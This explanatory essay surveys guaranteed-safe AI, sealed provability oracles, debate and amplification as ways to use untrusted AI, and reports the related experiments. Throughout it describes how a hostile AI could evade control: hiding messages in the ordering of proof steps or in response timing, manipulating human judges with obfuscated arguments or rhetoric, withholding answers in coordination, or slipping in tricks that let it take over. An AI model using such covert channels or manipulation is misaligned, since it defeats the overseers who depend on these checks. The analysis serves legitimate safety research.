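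The record is more mixed for cryptography. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries whose developer, Cryspen, advertises formal verification. Nine were in unverified code, including a bug that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Cryspen answered in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software (2026), then reported three. Two were in the mathematical specification of an encryption standard, and the third was in a correctness proof that the documentation described as complete. By April 2026, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) counted sixteen flaws across six projects, including false proofs and unsound axioms. The checker accepts axioms without proof, so a developer who adds a false one can prove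 anything.

These cases support the critics' view of where problems end up. They also show that the problems tend to be in places people can identify, where a fuzzer or a careful reader can find them. But these cases all involve software, where the model can in principle match the real system bit for bit, and Dickson's main complaint is about the physical world.

### Models that are accurate without being exact

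Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers both Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds. Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect, but points out that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, "the temperature stays below 50 degrees" may be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. A safety proof needs a sound overapproximation, which is a model that allows everything the real system can do and perhaps much that it can't.

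For the tank, let b be the most the pump can add in one step, and t the highest level at which the controller may still add water. The proof works whenever t + b ≤ 10. The original design has b = 2 and t = 8. An engineer who doesn't trust the pump can assume b = 3.5 and set t = 6.5, and the proof then covers the worn valve without anyone modeling how valves wear.

The drawback is that the controller now stops adding water at a lower level, and somebody still has to justify the figure of 3.5. If the engineer knows so little about the pump that b has to be 10, the controller can add water only when the tank is empty. If b has to be higher than 10, the only controller that can be proved safe is one that never adds water. In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that such approximations are feasible for real problems without becoming vacuous in this way.

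Omohundro replied under Dickson's post that physics does have a complete set of rules, because the standard model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary experience, away from black holes and the early universe. Other readers objected that nobody can compute ordinary events from those rules. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and fluids, and many of these are based on measurements. One reader doubted that an expert who knew the fundamental theory but had never seen an experiment could predict how water freezes under pressure.

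Omohundro's better reply is that a proof often doesn't need a simulation. For a weight on an ideal spring, with mass m, stiffness k, distance x from rest and velocity v, the energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² never changes. Since ½mv² is never negative, ½kx² can't exceed E, so x can never exceed √(2E/k), however long the weight swings. An upper limit on the starting energy is therefore enough to calculate an upper limit on the distance, which answers Dickson's demand for complete starting data, at least for springs. Another commenter thought it very unlikely that anything so neat exists for brains or neural networks. Omohundro agreed that the detailed behaviour of intelligent systems is hard to predict, and would instead put limits on what they can do.

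The two sides disagree most sharply about DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted machines that make DNA to require a proof of safety, but Hatfield-Dodds said that verifying DNA as safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Ammann proposes an overapproximation, a test that is stricter than necessary but easier to carry out. To guarantee that a virus will not infect people, the test would check every protein the virus codes for against every protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. This would require modelling only a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, rather than a whole body. The test would also ban some useful gene therapies, and Ammann admits that the full scheme is too hard for current technology.

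Omohundro's simpler answer is to have a biosafety board list the permitted sequences and to prove only that the machine makes nothing else. Engineers could plausibly prove this because it is a claim about a machine, not biology. But it is narrower than the claim in the 2023 paper, which also called for AI systems to design only molecules that are provably safe for humans. And it fits Hatfield-Dodds's description very well, because the biological judgement has moved to the board.

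Supporters largely concede the objection where human behavior is involved. Ammann says the approach suits fields with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. A commenter asked what a sound overapproximation of human psychology would even look like. Ammann's post proposes a way to limit the damage rather than a model of human psychology. If the AI must also prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can choose only whether to give the answer or withhold it, which lets it send at most one bit of information. Another commenter noted that the AI might send more through its response time or energy use.

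A related difficulty arises even among computers. An engineer can prove that a program resists attack by knowing about that program, but proving that it never harms any other system would require knowing about all the others, including their undiscovered bugs. One reader of Dickson's post gave the example of a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown flaw in someone's database server. Omohundro plans to make the servers provably secure as well. This would work once people had replaced most of the world's software and hardware, a transition he expects to be very hard, possibly with loss of life.

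### Monitors, backups and the word "guarantee"

In addition to the model, Ammann uses a monitor that compares what happens while the system runs with what the model predicted, and switches to a more cautious backup if they differ. For the tank, a monitor could shut the pump as soon as the level rose by more than 2 units in one step. If the valve began letting in 3 units per step when the level was 2, the monitor would shut the pump at 5, before the level could rise to 8 and then overflow at 11. If the fault began at level 8, the monitor would detect it only after the tank had overflowed. A monitor therefore needs some safety margin, and is most useful against faults that grow slowly or can be detected early.

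The black-box simplex architecture reduces what people have to prove about an advanced controller by pairing it with a simpler backup. At each moment, they have to show only that the system will spend the next couple of steps in states from which the backup could still bring it to safety, not that the advanced controller is safe indefinitely. When a check fails, the backup takes over. This is a good answer to Dickson's worry that guarantees will hold only for short periods, because the design needs only short guarantees. But it doesn't help if the model is wrong about which states the backup can recover from.

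Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but thinks it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This goes too far, because the proof shows that the system is safe if the model fits, and monitoring is still useful for finding signs that it doesn't. But the objection is a fair criticism of the word "guaranteed". A commenter who works on guaranteed safe AI similarly complained that people who think of the approach as several imperfect layers of protection shouldn't call it guaranteed. Ammann replies to the charge of overclaiming that a guarantee can be an upper limit on probability, such as at most a 1% chance that a component overheats, rather than a promise that nothing will go wrong. But the 1% limit depends on the model just as much as a yes-or-no answer would.

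Dickson raises one more problem that no model of the world would solve. Even with a valid proof about a machine, people need a way to know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. Ammann would attach the proof to the machine cryptographically and use tamper-resistant hardware. Ammann accepts that people would then have to trust the hardware, which means trust has again been moved rather than removed.

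### Comparing a list of assumptions with an AI's motives

Ammann's most general reply is that every plan for making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world that may be wrong, and that this one at least requires people to write them down. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes how a person can then check the short, readable part of an argument while a machine checks the long, mechanical part. For the tank, the readable part is a few lines stating that the tank holds 10 units and starts empty, that only the pump adds water, and that the pump adds at most 2 units at a time. An engineer who doubts the last line can measure the flow, correct the number and run the checker again, and it will reject the old controller. The correction then applies to every later controller, whichever AI designs it.

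People can't list an AI's motives this way. If the AI misbehaves and they retrain it, they may not be able to tell whether its aims have changed or only its behaviour under observation, whereas a valve works the same whether or not an engineer is watching. This difference is the best reason to think that moving the trust is worth the trouble, and neither Dickson nor Hatfield-Dodds refutes it for systems whose assumptions fit on a page.

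An untrusted AI makes wrong assumptions more dangerous. Many controllers satisfy the original proof, and some never let the level get near 8, so with one of those the worn valve might do no harm for years. But an AI that knew about the valve and wanted to cause a flood could submit a controller that takes the level straight to 8 and then adds more water. The danger is even greater if the AI also helped write the world model.

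A list of assumptions also contains only what people thought to include. The lean-zip developers, for example, wrote down no assumption about headers that contain false information. Kang and Kim note that many proofs can share a checker, a logic and a set of definitions, but for each system they deploy, people have to test again whether the model fits reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Hatfield-Dodds also set supporters the exercise of writing a world model and a specification for a biology laboratory that would block dangerous outcomes without blocking legitimate research.

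Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024) suggests a much easier project, designing a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against $1,000 from a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that the project would fail. Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has produced a formally verified design and made at least three copies of the lock. The co-author wins if such locks exist and experts have tried and failed to pick one by the end of 2027. While they were settling the terms, another reader remarked that defining "pick a lock" is a large part of the difficulty, because any definition will have holes its author did not anticipate.

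## The objection that a safe theorem prover is not useful enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued that if the proof checker is sound and the AI can't get around it, the system might well be safe, but nobody could do anything important enough with it. He presents the argument as a conversation in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, which he wrote with others for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is the usual system of axioms for mathematics. An oracle, in this field, is an AI that only answers questions.

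*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) draws on 2012 work on oracles by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom to explain why perfectly confining an AI is not enough. The AI can still affect the world through its answers, and it might use them to bribe, blackmail or charm people into releasing it.

### From a chamber on the Moon to a single bit

In the dialogue, Alice keeps adding restrictions to an oracle and Bob keeps looking for ways around them.

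| Alice's restriction | What it should prevent | Bob's objection |
|---|---|---|
| The AI only answers questions. | Direct action in the world | If its goals go wrong, it may want to do other things. |
| It sits in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with one radio link to Earth. | Physical action by an AI with the wrong goals | Currents in its circuits affect the radio waves that leave the chamber. |
| It runs inside three layers of simulation and knows nothing about its hardware. | Signals sent by manipulating the hardware | It can manipulate the person who reads the answers. |
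| Nobody tells it about humans. | Manipulation that relies on knowing its readers | It can deduce a lot from its own code. |
| Each answer is only a few bits long. | Persuasive messages | It can signal through the timing of its answers. |
| People control the timing. | Signals through timing | A few bits are of little use, and they may be bad advice. |

Alice thinks a few bits of output from an AI could be very useful, because people could ask it which of two policies would better get the world through the dangers of AI. Bob replies that even so short an answer could be false, and that a hostile AI would name whichever policy made a later hostile AI more likely.

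Alice's last restriction deals with this. The AI may submit only ZF proofs of theorems that people chose in advance. A verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and thermite then destroys the verifier. The AI can't obtain a 1 for a statement that has no proof, so it can only choose whether to supply a proof or withhold it.

Bob agrees that this "might actually work", but says it is now useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, has a proof. Bob asks how that would save the world. Alice says the oracle could take mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob accepts that some fields would be decades ahead, but thinks MIRI's research would have gained a week or a month, because most of the work there is thinking up theorems rather than proving them.

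So Alice proposes that the AI suggest the theorems too. This worries Bob again, because an AI that outlines a design for another AI and proves something about it has many ways to slip in a trick that later lets it take over.

### Why the proof has to be destroyed

Thermite is a reasonable precaution even for a valid proof, because a theorem usually has many proofs and the AI chooses among them. If a proof contains 100 pairs of steps that could come in either order, the AI can hide a 100-bit message in the ordering without making the proof invalid.

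In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano (2010) tried to get a proof without giving the AI this choice. He imagined many hostile genies, each of which cares most about avoiding punishment. The owner asks one genie for a proof of length 1, the next for a proof of length 2, and so on, and sees only whether each succeeded. Once a length works, the owner asks more genies whether a proof of that length begins with 0, then 00 or 01, and so on until the whole proof is known. The result is the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs the genies could find, so no genie picked it. A faster version needs about 80 questions for a proof a trillion symbols long, using one binary search of about 40 steps to find the length and another to add random constraints until a single proof is left.

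The scheme depends on every genie supplying a proof whenever it can. Commenters pointed out that the genies might coordinate without communicating. Some could withhold short proofs and take the punishment, so that the proof eventually produced contained a harmful message. Christiano first defended the assumption, then added a note to the post saying "This scheme doesn't work at all."

The same difficulty affects any long series of one-bit answers. The verifier guarantees every "yes", but a "no" may only mean that the AI kept quiet. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly warn about splitting up answers. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but they want one of 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. If they ask each of two oracles for half the answer, both halves may be safe while the combination is dangerous.

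Armstrong and O'Rourke also designed an oracle that gives longer answers without proofs. An oracle that is switched off before anyone reads its answer gains nothing by manipulating people, but it also gains nothing by being helpful. Their design therefore hides the answer on rare, random occasions, when an automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the prediction. The reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if the answer o stays hidden and 0 otherwise, and S scores o against the true value F, for example as −(F − o)². The oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. This could work for share prices or medical trials, but unlike a proof requirement, it relies on the AI optimizing for this reward and nothing else.

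### The argument as three premises

Bob's case against the sealed oracle comes down to this:

1. Only a strategically decisive output, meaning one that would by itself greatly reduce the danger from advanced AI, is worth building such a system for.
2. Nobody can write down a theorem in advance whose proof would be such an output.
3. If the AI chooses the theorems, it regains a channel through which it can steer people.

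Yudkowsky's word for "strategically decisive" is "pivotal". His essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), which MIRI published, explains why he sets the standard so high. He expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world with AI within about two years of the first. A safe system that doesn't stop them leaves everyone in the same danger, and he gives a sponge as an example of something that is very safe but wouldn't help. His example of something powerful enough is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He doesn't advocate this, but uses it to indicate how much power would be needed.

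Yudkowsky has no objection in principle to theorem provers. In a 2021 conversation with Ngo, he said that if proving theorems could save the world, that plan would "immediately trump everything else", though he wouldn't know how to build the prover without killing everybody. He imagined aliens who would give us a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory. He thought a fairly shallow AI, trained on huge numbers of proof patterns, might be enough for that. But he did not think "help us solve alignment" was a task of that kind.

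### Whether modest outputs can add up

Bob has granted that the sealed oracle might be safe, so the first premise is about time. Other developers are building AI without such restrictions, and modest benefits may come too slowly to matter.

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, rejects the idea of a pivotal act. Christiano argues that AI can help by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly and using up opportunities that a hostile AI would otherwise have used to grow. None of these has to be decisive. Christiano also thinks the search for single decisive acts produces unrealistic plans, such as a laboratory gaining overwhelming power over governments to restrict computers. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* similarly argues that many people and institutions could change humanity's course together, which would require more coordination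 but carry less extreme risks.

This is a good reply to the demand for one decisive act, but Christiano was writing about aligned AI, which can help in all these ways without a proof for each. An untrusted AI behind a proof checker can contribute only what people can specify. How much these contributions add up to depends on how they fit together. If an attacker can enter a power company's network through any of 100 programs, proving 99 of them secure still leaves a way in. Each proof helps more when the attacker has to get through several barriers in turn, because a proved barrier gives protection even when the others are weak.

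### Theorems that people can write in advance

The second premise looks strongest when the theorems are about pure mathematics. But a commenter on Arbital observes that the provability oracle is essentially equivalent to a good SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true. People could use it to ask whether any solution of a given size, such as a circuit, a program or a proof, passes a given automatic test.

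People can therefore choose a specification S for software in advance, and write down the theorem "some program of at most 10,000 bytes satisfies S" before the program exists. Bob's evidence comes from one unusual research field and doesn't carry over to software. MIRI's researchers may rarely know which theorem they want, but people who need a secure file reader know fairly well what they want to prove about it.

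But a single bit reveals only that such a program exists. To use the program, people have to release all of it, and a 10,000-byte program is 80,000 bits. Proof-carrying code is a much wider channel than the oracle Bob approved, and the AI can choose any program that satisfies S. People could instead extract the program bit by bit, as in Christiano's scheme, but that again assumes that the AI answers whenever it can. Christiano adds that taking away the AI's choice doesn't help if the typical solution is dangerous, for example if almost all cures for cancer would also wipe out humanity.

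The objection is stronger for outputs that would be decisive. "This design for a superintelligence is safe" can be stated as a theorem only after somebody has defined "safe" mathematically for a system acting in the real world. Anyone who could do that would already have solved much of the problem that the theorem prover was supposed to help with.

### Whether anyone needs to read the proof

Nobody has to read the proof to know that the theorem is true, so the AI can't use it to persuade anyone. But in mathematics the proof is often more valuable than knowing that the theorem is true, and the thermite would destroy the proof. A commenter under Christiano's 2010 post asked what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would allow that assuming it would not, and another answered that such proofs usually bring new methods. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, made great progress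 on the modularity conjecture, which mathematicians proved in full a few years later.

With software the loss is much smaller, because people want the program and can throw the proof away. This also weakens the third premise. An AI that proposes theorems for people to read can influence them, as Bob says, but it can invent all the intermediate theorems a long proof needs if only the checker sees them. People only need to choose the final statement. If they can't decide on one, they could let the AI pick from a list they wrote. A list of 1,024 statements gives it 10 bits of influence, far less than it would have by writing an essay on how to design an AI.

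### Can people check a decisive plan?

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claims more broadly that "there is no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable". He argues that if people can't already carry out a decisive plan themselves, it must rely on facts about the world that the AI has discovered and they haven't, so they can't work out everything the plan would do. If they do understand all the effects of an AI's plan in advance, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field.

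Christiano calls this probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In research and development, he writes, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He also says this point is not central to his hopes for alignment.

A formal proof avoids part of Yudkowsky's objection, because people don't have to follow the proof themselves or foresee every effect of the plan. But if a plan depends on unfamiliar biology, people can't tell whether the world model describes that biology correctly, and his objection applies in full. The objection is much weaker for a program whose specification mentions only the computer it runs on.

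*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives a simple counterexample to Christiano's generalisation. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it stops. One commenter answered that a customer can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop, and another that the customer can demand a proof that the program stops. Sceptics replied that an adversary would look for programs that seem obviously fine but aren't, and that if people often missed such tricks, they wouldn't know it. The first commenter had looked at entries in a contest for innocent-looking malicious code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out.

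Guaranteed safe AI proposes requiring a proof, which answers the counterexample when people can state what they want proved. When they can't, recent experience with AI programmers supports the sceptics. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that verifying coding agents' solutions has become harder than generating them. Every automatic test only approximates what people want, and training an AI to pass the test widens the gap between the two.

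## Debate and amplification as other ways to use an untrusted AI

Most of the questions people want to ask a powerful AI have no formal statement. For example, nobody can write a theorem whose proof would settle whether a transit plan suits a city or whether a contract does what the client wants. Even Dalrymple and colleagues, who want formal guarantees, admit that "harm" and "causation" are hard to define formally in general. If people accept only proved outputs, they can't use the AI for most of what they want to ask. Supporters of debate and amplification propose that people judge the AI's answers themselves, with help from AI.

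Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, use contracts as an example. The meaning of a contract depends on how people would read it, and misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. Paying experts to read every line of every long contract an AI drafts would be far too expensive. But if a second AI pointed to a disputed clause, an expert could easily settle the dispute. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman hopes that whenever people rely on an AI's answer, the support for it will end at a point where a person fully understands why the answer is correct. People would then use the AI as a tool to reach the answer, without deferring to it much.

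### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game for two AIs and a human judge:

1. Both AIs receive a question.
2. Each AI states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most useful true information.
5. One AI's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from helping its opponent.

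Developers train the AIs by having them play this game many times, usually as two copies of the same network.

In the paper's example, two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who had never thought about passports can now decide by checking one fact. A full comparison would cover beaches, weather, prices and more, but the debate covers only the point on which the AIs still disagree. The judge can skip the rest because Alice would have used a better objection to Bali if she had one. In the same way, an amateur who can't tell whether a move in Go is good can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

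Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting, and they ran a small one in which an AI judge had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing the pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time if the dishonest player had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time if that player could change its answer during the game.

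### What a judge can settle in theory

A judge who can only check what a single AI hands over can settle problems in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. For example, 239 is a certificate that 1,111,111 has a factor between 2 and 1,000. If the question is whether a statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols, the proof itself is the certificate.

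PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in NP, because a computer can try all the short certificates one after another, reusing the same memory. Researchers expect PSPACE to be much larger than NP. For example, it includes working out which player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

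Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect play, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, even if the judge can do only polynomial-time checks. The proof uses the known result that every PSPACE problem can be written as a statement of the form "there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that ... the judge says yes". In the debate, Alice chooses the values after "there is" and Bob chooses the values after "for every", so Alice can force a win exactly when the statement is true.

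For example, there are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven.

1. Alice has to split her total. She says there are 4 primes below 8 and 3 from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the 3.
2. She says there is 1 from 8 to 11 and 2 from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the 2.
3. She says there is 1 in 12 and 13, and 1 in 14 and 15. Bob disputes the count for 14 and 15.
4. She says 14 is not prime but 15 is. Bob disputes 15, and the judge sees that 15 = 3 × 5.

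If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, so Bob can keep choosing a false half until only one number is left. Forty halvings are enough for all the numbers up to about a trillion, and the judge has to test only the last one.

A judge doesn't need two AIs when a problem is mathematically precise. A theorem shows that a judge can check any claim in PSPACE by asking a single untrusted AI suitable random questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this theorem fails if the computation includes calls to a black box, such as a person's judgement, which can be consulted but not written out as a formula. Competition between two AIs restores some of the lost efficiency, so the second AI is most useful for questions that formal proof can't handle.

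Irving and colleagues present the PSPACE result only as an analogy. The result assumes that both AIs play perfectly, which may take exponentially many steps. In the prime-counting example, Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is wrong, so he has to count primes himself.

### How amplification works

In amplification there is no opponent. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts for AI assistants, and the AI then learns to give the team's answer on its own. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a loop:

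1. A person takes a question and thinks of a smaller question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of the AI answers the smaller question. The person asks more of them, possibly building on earlier answers, and then answers the original question.
3. Developers train the AI to predict the team's answer from the original question alone.
4. Copies of the improved AI become the assistants in the next round.

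The AI's answers are random at first, so the person does all the work. Once the AI learns to answer easy questions, the person can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, which the AI then learns to answer too. In a 2021 AXRP podcast interview, Barnes described this as a growing tree. One model imitates a person doing small tasks, the next imitates a person with a team of such helpers, and further rounds add more levels.

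Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing two designs for a transit system this way. The person might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits further into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Weighing the answers requires value judgements, and the AI is supposed to learn those from the person along with the facts.

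The paper's experiments used five toy problems, with a simple program in place of the person. In one, the AI was given a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to work out where an item would be after up to 63 shuffles. The program could only split the problem into smaller ones, such as turning 32 shuffles into 16 shuffles followed by 16 more. The AI learned all five tasks almost as fast as when it was trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't show that people can split up real questions.

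In theory, debate and amplification can solve the same problems, because PSPACE, the class debate can reach, is also the class of problems that can be solved by splitting them up to a polynomial depth. Irving and colleagues think debate has an advantage when there are too many possible subquestions. For example, if a judge can compare any two of 1,000 holiday destinations, debate can find the best one in two statements. Alice names a destination, and Bob wins if he names a better one. Amplification would have to compare the destinations in pairs, then compare the winners, and so on through about ten levels.

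Amplification also assumes more about the AI than debate does. Christiano and colleagues count it as an advantage over human teams that developers train every copy only to answer its question, so nobody has to manage incentives or conflicting preferences. But nobody can assume that an untrusted AI will only try to answer its question. If one of ten assistants lies, no opponent tells the person which one. Irving and colleagues suggest training the AI that asks the subquestions to expose inconsistencies in the answers, which would make amplification much more like debate.

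### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people argued about physics questions before human judges. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop most of them. One trick was to say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. For AI debaters, the remedy is cross-examination. Whenever an AI makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the AI, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't choose the convenient meaning.

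They found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can find. Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is very hard to factor. The honest debater runs a quick test which proves that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime and splits this into two claims, that it has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X. One of these must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. The dishonest debater can keep splitting whichever half is examined next. The judge finally looks at one narrow range, which almost certainly contains no factor, and finds that the dishonest debater was right about it.

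In a debate, a long honest argument looks nearly the same to the judge as one with a hidden mistake. Every step the judge examines in the honest argument is correct, but the opponent insists there is a mistake somewhere else.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to recognise the RSA trick, but they constructed less obvious versions for all the physics questions they studied. To defend an answer that may be wrong, a debater picks a relevant subclaim that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts the subclaim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong, some of the subclaims will almost certainly be false, though even the person who made up the argument may not know which ones. Together, the subclaims can support nearly any conclusion.

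They conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA. MA is like NP, except that the judge may check the certificate by random sampling, with a small chance of error. In theory, obfuscation therefore reduces the power of debate from PSPACE to nearly that of a proof checker.

They also note that if there is enough computing power to check every step, the debaters might as well write out their whole arguments for an AI that imitates a human judge to check. For formal proofs, a kernel already checks every step, so making a proof longer doesn't hide a false one. Obfuscation is a problem for debate because judging every step would take too much human effort.

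### Debate between AIs with limited computing power

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoid obfuscation by having one AI write everything out. They call their method doubly-efficient debate, because it limits the work of both the honest AI and the judge. The simplest version has three steps:

1. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge.
2. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong.
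3. People judge that step, and their verdict decides the debate.

Bob can find a bad step in an incorrect argument by checking every step, and a correct argument has no bad step for him to name. His work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the argument, while the number of human judgements stays the same.

In another version of debate, people may disagree about a step. Suppose Alice, an AI, is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods. Alice has to estimate what share of people would agree that the flaw is there, say 75%. If Bob objects, human raters vote, and Alice wins when the result is close enough to 75%. The theorem requires that small changes in human opinion have a limited effect on the final answer. If no judgement's probability changes by more than ε, the probability of the final answer can change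 by at most Kε, for some number K. The number of human judgements needed grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. With the constants in the paper's protocol, K = 1 still requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step.

The theorem also assumes that both AIs can predict human judgements accurately, and it doesn't cover mistakes that people make consistently on certain questions. Alice's argument must be short enough to write out in full in a form that people could check. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an argument that is short for an AI may become impossibly long when every step has to be simple enough for a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked their main theorem in Lean, which gives good reason to trust the mathematics but can't show that people judge as the theorem assumes.

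*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method that doesn't require Alice to write everything out. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part where she thinks Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that part. At the last level, people judge the answer. Alice gets a larger reward the further off Bob was, but only if she was right about whether his estimate was too high or too low.

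Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. The part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she uses the same trick on that part, his error at the next level is about 0.01. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw even she can't find.

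To win, an honest Alice must be able to answer every subquestion correctly, so that she notices when Bob gives a true part a low probability. Her argument must also be stable, meaning that if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some fairly small number ρ. In the paper's example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. If one sixth of all the studies turned out to be flawed, there would still be no majority against the drug, and here ρ is 4. But if an argument has q parts and fails whenever any one of them is false, as a mathematical proof does, ρ is q, and the method saves no work compared with reading the whole argument. Prover-estimator debate therefore works best for conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, which are hard to turn into formal proofs.

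Bob can defeat a dishonest Alice even when her argument is unstable, but the bound on his work contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts at each split. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. He also wins only on average over many questions, whereas a sound proof checker's guarantee covers every output it accepts. An AI that lied on one question in a million could still have an excellent average. A faulty definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem of the paper's first version, and a corrected version appeared in July 2026.

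### Experiments with human and AI judges

Early experiments gave mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that short debates didn't help judges in the first studies. In studies from 2023 and 2024, debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Without this advantage, it was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

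Carro and colleagues tested debate without hidden texts on 507 human judges. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about an unfamiliar technology, such as mirror life, and another copy argued for a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single AI argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the AI. The change in accuracy there, from 51.3% to 48.8%, was not significant.

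This is evidence that debate helps people, but 57.6% is not much better than tossing a coin. The best protocol combined the votes of small groups of judges, weighted by confidence, and reached 65.3%. Confident judges were more reliable, but even those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right only 75% of the time.

Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance. These results are a problem for any plan to replace expensive human judges with weaker AI models.

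Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can sway human judges. Each of 369 people read a debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or logical fallacies. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers tested each style on both the side accusing the real culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect, so the shift reflects the style rather than which side was right. They kept only debates in which the manipulation had swayed at least one of six AI models. This probably makes the effect larger than that of an average rhetorical trick, but an AI trained to win debates would also keep the tricks that work.

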